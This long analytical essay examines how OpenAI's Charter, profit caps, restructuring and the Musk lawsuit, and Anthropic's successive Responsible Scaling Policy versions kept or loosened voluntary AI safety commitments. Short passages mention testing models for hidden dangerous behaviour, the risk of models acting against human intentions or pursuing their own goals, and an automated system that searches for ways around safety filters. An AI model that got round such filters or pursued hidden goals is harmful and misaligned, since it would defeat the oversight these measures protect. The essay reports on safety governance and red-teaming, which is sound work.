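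In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. In it, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

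This promise is unusually generous, but OpenAI decides when it applies. OpenAI has to judge whether a rival shares its values, how careful the rival is and how close it is to AGI, and the Charter leaves the terms of any assistance to case-by-case agreements. A competitor that thought it qualified would have nobody to appeal to. There is no publicly known case of OpenAI applying the clause. The condition may never have been met, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily broken the promise, but nobody has seen it give anything up to keep it. Stopping now would mean giving up much of an $852 billion business, rather than the research programme it had in 2018.

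### Returns capped at a hundred times

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control so it could sell stakes to investors and pay for more computing power. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose an investor put $10 million into that first round, with a cap of $1 billion. If her stake eventually entitles her to $400 million, she keeps all of it, and the nonprofit gets nothing from the cap. If it entitles her to $5 billion, she keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $4 billion. The nonprofit therefore benefits from the cap only if AGI makes OpenAI richer than almost any company in history, well beyond even a spectacular success by start-up standards. In 2019 that seemed remote enough that investors gave up very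 little by agreeing to the cap.

OpenAI had a safety reason for the cap as well as a charitable one. In its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said the cap removed the incentive to capture value "without bound and risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". By that reasoning, removing the cap would bring the incentive back.

Musk later argued in court that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had already removed the caps, the Daily Journal reported. The essay seems to contradict this, since it appeared a month after Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal and describes the cap as still in place. But OpenAI never published the terms it gave later investors, so the deal may have loosened the cap.

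### The board dismisses Altman

Under this structure, the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within five days, he had returned and three of those four directors had left the board.

OpenAI's employees had expected to sell some of their shares to outside investors within weeks, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. If OpenAI collapsed, there would be no sale. Reuters reported on the Monday that some investors were considering suing the board.

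By then Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them.

Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal power to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees changed what the board could achieve by using it. Without that offer, employees who walked out would have lost their salaries and probably most of the value of their shares, so a threat to leave together would have been hard to believe. The offer let them continue the same work at Microsoft, which already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, they would have controlled a nearly empty laboratory while its former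 staff worked on AGI for a company with no charitable mission.

The three outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman held no shares, so they had no personal payoff to resist. The pressure came from people who did have money at stake and whose cooperation the board needed. Rules that keep directors financially disinterested address the directors' own temptation to renege, but they do not solve the problem of pressure from others.

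It is unclear how much the money mattered to the staff, because many were loyal to Altman and angry that the board had barely explained its decision. The dispute also wasn't simply about safety and profit. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board found, according to OpenAI's summary, that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. If the board had acted for a clear safety reason and explained it well, more of the staff might have been willing to stay.

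### The plan to end nonprofit control

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. They could reportedly turn their investment into debt if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank led a $40 billion investment, announced in March 2025, that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These terms tied the money directly to the restructuring, whereas in most of the cases so far the link between money and a weakened promise has to be inferred from timing.

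OpenAI announced its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charity in "health care, education, and science". The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), in which former OpenAI employees and legal advocates compared the plan with what came before and after it. The nonprofit's stake was reportedly about $30 billion. That figure looked low in February 2025, when a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. The board turned the offer down.

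In May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control, though the profit caps would still be removed. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the rest.

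| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
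| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | 9 to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

OpenAI originally proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it completed the restructuring with the nonprofit still in control and kept its investors. Giving up that control was therefore not necessary to secure the capital. Removing the profit caps may have been, because neither the original plan nor the final version kept them.

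The caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI both count as revised. OpenAI changed them openly, before any investor is known to have reached a cap and before anyone had declared that AGI existed. As with the oil companies, the revision came when keeping the promise had cost little so far but was starting to look expensive.

### What the attorneys general obtained

An attorney general could object to the restructuring in a way that staff and campaigners could not. In Delaware the office legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. The main ones were these:

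- The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The nonprofit keeps its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework would allow it.
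- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the PBC's board but may not be a member of it. Within a year, a second director of the nonprofit must also be someone from outside the PBC's board.
- A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent of management.
- The PBC must use the principles in the Charter to carry out its mission.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights, and its senior executives must be available to meet them at least every quarter.

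The rule on safety decisions goes well beyond the balancing that ordinary PBC law requires. OpenAI also wrote it into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so the company can't drop it by publishing a new policy. Two state governments now monitor a promise that once depended mostly on a board's goodwill, and California has since shown that it will take OpenAI to court over safety.

How much the nonprofit can do with these powers is less certain. In October 2025, all but one of its directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they would largely be supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain also points out that other shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, although they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The PBC's board decides which of its own members count as independent. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that apparently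 sets out the scope of the safety committee's authority. The duty to put the mission first covers only safety and security, so it doesn't clearly extend to lobbying, where the company's interests may also conflict with the public's.

Stopping a release would also be expensive for the foundation. If it cut OpenAI's share price by 10 percent, the foundation would lose about $14 billion on paper, based on its holdings at the end of 2025. A foundation created by a hospital sale usually avoids this problem because it is paid in cash and keeps no stake in the hospital.

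### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

OpenAI's chairman argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the restructuring gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, and it promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. It had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

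OpenAI also needed the capital. It was losing money, and training its models took more than any donor could provide. The analyst Nate Elliott told O'Brien that OpenAI "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital. At Musk's trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. If it had kept its original structure and run out of money, the nonprofit would have had full control of a laboratory that no longer had any influence in AI.

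Critics see the same transaction as a transfer of charitable wealth to private owners. The consumer group Public Citizen called it "impermissible". Not For Private Gain calls the deal a loss for the public unless the foundation's new stake is worth as much as its old one plus all the profits above the caps. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate this properly, because OpenAI has published neither the caps nor the full terms of the foundation's right to extra shares.

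To illustrate what the answer depends on, suppose the old caps limited all the other owners together to $1 trillion, an invented figure, and the nonprofit had 2 percent of the payouts plus everything above that limit. The new structure gives the nonprofit a flat 26 percent, leaving aside later share issues and any extra shares.

| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the old caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
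|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

So the nonprofit is far better off under the new terms if OpenAI becomes one of the world's most valuable companies, but far worse off if OpenAI becomes several times more valuable than that. OpenAI designed the caps for the second case.

The right to extra shares, called a warrant, partly makes up for this. It takes effect if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17 percent a year and would imply a company worth roughly $5 trillion. The foundation's filing includes $26.8 billion for rights to OpenAI shares, presumably the warrant, on top of $140.2 billion for its existing stake. But a 2025 estimate is of little use for predicting how many shares the foundation would get in the best case.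 Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the deadline gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better.

Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. The argument has some merit, since competition should keep any one company's profits down. But in that case investors would rarely reach the caps, and removing them would be worth little. Investors who pressed for their removal presumably thought there was a real chance of reaching them, though some may have just wanted ordinary shares, which are easier to value and to sell to the public.

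### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in federal court in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to give the nonprofit as much as $150 billion.

Both sides had documents from the early years. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Altman stated a preference but made no promise, much like a *Golden Balls* contestant who says "I came here to split." In private notes from later that year, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would have been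 a lie if they changed to a benefit corporation three months later. He evidently thought then that converting might betray someone's trust. OpenAI had emails in which Musk himself discussed a for-profit company and wanted majority control of it. Its lawyers argued that he had given his $38 million without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

The jury did not decide between these accounts. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had sued too late and "did not rule on the merits", Fortune (2026) reported. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021,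 three years before he filed. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026).

Microsoft, which Musk had accused of aiding the breach, owes nothing, but accounts differ on why. The Daily Journal reports that the jury cleared it because the claim against it was also late, while Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors did not need to decide the claim.

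Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult and said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

When a promise weakens in stages, it is hard to say when it was broken. Musk dated the breach to Microsoft's investment in 2023. OpenAI argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had openly created the for-profit arm in 2019. Under the jury's finding, someone in Musk's position had to sue by 2024 at the latest over conduct he knew of in 2021. At that time ChatGPT did not exist and OpenAI was worth a small fraction of $852 billion. A donor who waits to see whether a small change leads to a large one may therefore lose the right to sue over either.

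### The Charter and the mission statement in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside for another project. The Charter, including its clause on stepping aside, was still on OpenAI's website in June, and the PBC had agreed with two attorneys general to follow it. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office had called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, therefore goes too far in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside.

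The clause could still lapse, as Finnair's old climate target did. It isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain questions whether it legally binds the company, and OpenAI has published nothing about how it would carry out the clause. OpenAI does say in its new principles that it expects it may have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But this would be a joint pause, and it wouldn't require OpenAI to let a competitor win.

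The Charter would be most awkward to apply to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which presents itself as the more safety-conscious company. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue by August 2026. Revenue doesn't measure how close a company is to AGI, and OpenAI could reasonably say that it is ahead or level. But if OpenAI ever fell clearly behind, it would have to decide whether its largest competitor was value-aligned, and its whole business would depend on the answer.

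OpenAI has also rewritten the mission statement in its tax filings several times. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) highlights the removal of the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings year by year and finds that the 2024 filing cut nearly everything, leaving a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The 2015 promise to work free of any need for financial return is also gone.

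The loss of "safely" matters less than the headlines suggest. The remaining sentence is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter, and the attorneys general secured a duty to put safety first, which is much stronger than one word in a tax filing. Nothing similar replaced the promise to be "unconstrained" by a need for financial return. OpenAI had in practice abandoned that promise by 2019, when it began selling investors a share of future profits, but a version of it stayed in the filings for years. For that period it looks more like a broken promise than a revised one, unless "unconstrained" only meant that the nonprofit itself had no investors to pay.

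### The foundation's first year and the share sale

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion in assets, more than any other American charity. It gave about $41 million that year to more than 200 organisations, or 0.025 percent of its year-end assets. That comparison is harsh, because the foundation had received its stake in OpenAI only two months before the year ended and can't spend shares in a private company until it finds a buyer for them.

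Giving has since risen sharply. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report published in December, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. In October, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), it announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, which can choose whether to use AI products and which ones. The approved $1 billion is 4 percent of the $25 billion that OpenAI committed. OpenAI set no date for spending the money when it announced the commitment, so the foundation has not missed a deadline.

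The foundation's power over safety is harder for outsiders to assess than its giving. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's alignment standards, but that explanation doesn't show whether the nonprofit's committee had any part in the decision. An effective committee might never need to issue a formal order, because managers would hold back models they expected it to reject, so its public record could look the same as that of a committee that never objected to anything.

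OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidential paperwork in June 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that Altman gave the work needed on safety and alignment as a reason and called this an "ill-advised moment". He may well have meant it, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since its losses were widening while Anthropic overtook it.

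A listing would change who can put pressure on the directors. The foundation's share of the company has already fallen from 26 to about 22.5 percent. If each share carries one vote and the foundation opposes removing a director, other shareholders now need about 86 percent of the remaining shares to reach two thirds. If new share sales reduced the foundation's stake to 10 percent, they would need only 74 percent. But a listing would also make it much easier for shareholders to sue on behalf of the mission. While OpenAI is private, they need a 2 percent stake to sue, worth about $17 billion at the June valuation, whereas after a listing they would need only $2 million in shares.

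## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made a promise about its own models, which it tests every few months, whereas OpenAI's promise to step aside depends on what a rival achieves and so can stay on its website for years. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion (Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by November 2026 it was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing allies who had helped build it. By then, Anthropic had revised the RSP eight times and dropped its most expensive promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

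### How version 1.0 worked

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the basic set. ASL-3 was stricter and applied to models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. It required stronger barriers against misuse and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it.

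Suppose a test in June shows that a new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and the filters to prevent this won't be ready until September. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to hold the model back until then, even if customers were waiting and a rival was about to release something similar. To avoid such surprises, Anthropic promised to test at least every three months and to leave a safety margin, so that a model could grow about sixfold before reaching the next threshold.

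Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had expected some of those safeguards to be beyond the reach of any single company, and had hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed them. The promise therefore required little of Anthropic in 2023, because the known safeguards were within its reach and those beyond it were years away and mostly unwritten.

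The policy also had a narrow exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, quotes a clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless "bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

### Revisions before the first real test

Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024 and admitted at the same time that it had not fully followed the first version (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed its latest tests three days late and had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

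The late tests, at least, broke a promise that was in force, though a trivial one. Outsiders know about it because Anthropic reported it. But Anthropic's main remedy was to relax the rules. It extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin, arguing that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably.

Version 2.0 also had a much wider escape clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Previously, the other developer had to be a bad actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would press the US government to regulate the risk.

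The next two revisions came just before the policy first became costly to follow. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had a model at the level below, so its first ASL-3 model would have required it to have defined the tests for ASL-4. It dropped that promise in March 2025. On 14 May, in version 2.2, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month.

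Anthropic justified the second change by arguing that someone building a weapon would be more likely to trick the model through its public interface than to steal it, and that few employees could carry out a theft. That may be true, but it was equally true when Anthropic wrote the stricter rule. The timing suggests that the company found the rule too hard to meet by the launch date, though no internal document that would settle this is public.

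Anthropic still kept its central promise the first time that promise applied. It built filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated ASL-3 as a precaution without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. It later described the cost as reasonable.

However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Since version 2.0, the policy had allowed Anthropic to replace the full public safeguards with access controls and monitoring for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. Anthropic may have kept its promise if the contractors qualified and it was monitoring them, but otherwise it broke the promise for eleven months.

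| Version | Loosened | Tightened | Company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | First version | $4 billion |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; wider escape clause | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written case that each model is safely below the thresholds | $18 billion |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | $62 billion |
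| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing | $62 billion |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; stronger security only recommended to the industry | Risk Reports, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and some outside review | $380 billion |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing clear | States that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it | $380 billion or more |
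| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | $380 billion or more |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new biological weapons requires a model that can replace a top specialist | The same threshold covers weapons about as harmful as Covid-19, not only far worse ones | $380 billion or more |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Higher threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | $380 billion or more |

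The values from 2024 onward are Anthropic's valuations in its most recent funding round at the time. They rose steadily, so almost any revision would have come at a record valuation. The kind of rule Anthropic loosened is more informative than the valuation at the time. In 2024 and 2025 it relaxed rules about testing and security, and in 2026 it gave up the rule that could stop a release.

### What changed in version 3.0

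Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and divided everything beyond them into two lists, one of things it would do regardless of what its rivals did and one of things it thought the whole industry should do.

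The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic planned to run experimental security projects, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and test its models for hidden dangerous behaviour. It recommended that the industry show that even thieves backed by the most capable states could not steal a model and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse one. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

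Anthropic must now delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that dramatically speeds up AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must wait until it has a strong safety case. This requirement lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

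Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic has no lead and not every rival is careful, so neither rule applies and Anthropic may carry on. It may also carry on if it can't tell how careful the third rival is, because both rules require evidence. A single careless or secretive rival is therefore enough to let Anthropic keep proceeding, which is now the default, whereas the old clause required it to pause unless a careless rival gave it a reason not to.

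The new policy is looser than TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) suggests. The article describes it as letting Anthropic release dangerous models if competitors have released comparable ones first, but the policy contains no such precondition. Its one procedural check applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway. Both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the decision. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of the board.

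Under the four outcomes, the pause commitment counts as revised, because Anthropic announced the change and had never publicly said that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. But it was a close call. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold, which version 3.0 abolished, would have required the company to make a full case that it had mitigated the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own.

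### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic presents the old promise as a collective action problem. It argues that the danger from AI depends on all the leading developers, so if only Anthropic stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

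Anthropic also said that its original plan had partly failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models existed before the results came in. Meanwhile, the US government had put competitiveness ahead of safety.

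Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to halt its business, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't quite crossed it. A company that can admit the danger without having to stop may describe it more accurately. The announcement about Opus 4.6 is consistent with this concern, though it doesn't show that anyone biased the assessment.

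Anthropic's argument that some safeguards are impossible is weaker. It cites a finding by the research institute RAND that security strong enough to resist the world's most capable attackers is "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise such security, but it doesn't justify dropping the promise to pause, because the original policy called for a pause when safeguards weren't ready.

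### What critics say was lost

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reads the new text as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He points out that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its decisions but decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

Many critics care less about the new text than about the old promise, which they had relied on. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct people who thought so, although the escape clause had always made the pause conditional. Anthropic had probably benefited from that belief. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the thousands of people it has recruited joined because it was known for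 some responsible practice, though he doesn't say how many joined because of the RSP. Any engineer who turned down another laboratory in 2024 because of the pause commitment could not undo that decision when the policy changed in 2026.

Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would give the lead to others. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else, which they preferred. They had also doubted for some time that Anthropic would ever pause.

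They defend the honesty of the change better than its effects. They concede that a public pause would have been a strong warning to governments, and that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while carrying on will have less impact. They also name promises that Anthropic could have made in exchange without falling behind, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, but Anthropic made none of them.

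### Competition or money?

Competition and money are hard to separate as motives because Anthropic would lose both influence and sales to rivals if it paused. The two motives still lead to different predictions in some cases.

Version 3.0 requires a delay in two cases, one of which is when Anthropic is far ahead. A delay would then lose Anthropic revenue but little influence, so a company that cared only about revenue would want to be free to release its models. The requirement therefore supports Anthropic's explanation, but the support is limited. A company in a close race rarely has clear evidence that nobody is near, so Anthropic may never have to give anything up to keep the promise.

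The old escape clause is evidence on the other side. It already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a careless rival was catching up, so fear of such a rival did not require a new policy. But using the clause would have been embarrassing, because Anthropic would have had to name the threshold, say that a competitor was ignoring it, and lobby the government about the danger while selling the model in question. Version 3.0 removes most of these requirements, although Anthropic must still explain its reasoning in its Risk Reports.

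The timing fits both explanations. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the idea dates from early 2025, when Anthropic was worth about a sixth as much as when version 3.0 appeared. The latest surge in value can't have given him the idea, though it may have made colleagues more willing to accept it. According to TBPN Digest, a spokeswoman said the change was unrelated to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

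The financial pressure on Anthropic has grown since then. By October 2026 it had promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of its filing for the stock-market listing. Because its obligations are about six times its cash, Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing, and a long pause would threaten its survival as well as its profits. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow the development of advanced AI on its own.

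Competition was probably a sincere reason for the change in February 2026, but probably not a sufficient one. Anthropic's leaders believed that falling behind would be bad for the world. That belief also protected an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they had little reason to look hard for flaws in the belief.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic presents the race as something its rivals impose on it. Some early supporters say Anthropic had assured them that it would not itself speed up the race. In March 2024, it released Claude 3 Opus, which matched or beat OpenAI's best model on many tests. The investor Dustin Moskovitz then said he had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Others who had talked to Amodei in the early years said they had a similar impression.

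Anthropic's public statements gave this some support. In March 2023 the company wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid accelerating progress. It also said it had withheld the first version of Claude in 2022 and released it only once the gap between it and other public models had narrowed.

However, nobody has produced a published promise by Anthropic to stay behind its competitors. The same 2023 statement argued that safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models. That spring, Anthropic also reportedly told investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Someone who read both documents would not have expected the company to hold back for long.

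Amodei most likely described an intention that listeners took for a commitment. A private assurance doesn't count as a voluntary commitment, because it isn't public. If he did give a private assurance, it lapsed, because Anthropic never announced that it had changed its mind. In November 2026 Amodei acknowledged the underlying conflict, writing that Anthropic can pull other companies toward better practices more strongly when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

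### Risk Reports

Version 3.0 replaced the pause with a disclosure requirement. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and another on 14 August, just within the six-month limit.

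These reports have been more candid than some critics expected. Anthropic made the contractor gap public in the August report, where it also raised its estimate of the risk from models acting against human intentions in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had doubted the reports would be useful and was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have kept to itself.

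METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism of the argument doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

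Anthropic had invited this review before its policy required one. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, or, since version 3.2, if the trustees ask for one. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release.

### The Roadmap by October 2026

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals but does not call them "hard commitments". It also says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them. By 19 October 2026, five of the original goals had concluded in some way, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

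| Goal set in February 2026 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April; one later deadline moved from May to September |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
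| Automated search for ways around the safety filters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

The last of these is a clear success. Anthropic compared its automated system with people outside the company whom it paid to look for weaknesses in its biological weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while people had needed weeks or months.

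The goal about Claude's principles went less well. Anthropic admitted that it had tested its arguments for the model's good behaviour less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed. That is a sensible reason to stop the checks, but Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after the deadline instead of recording the unfinished part as a miss.

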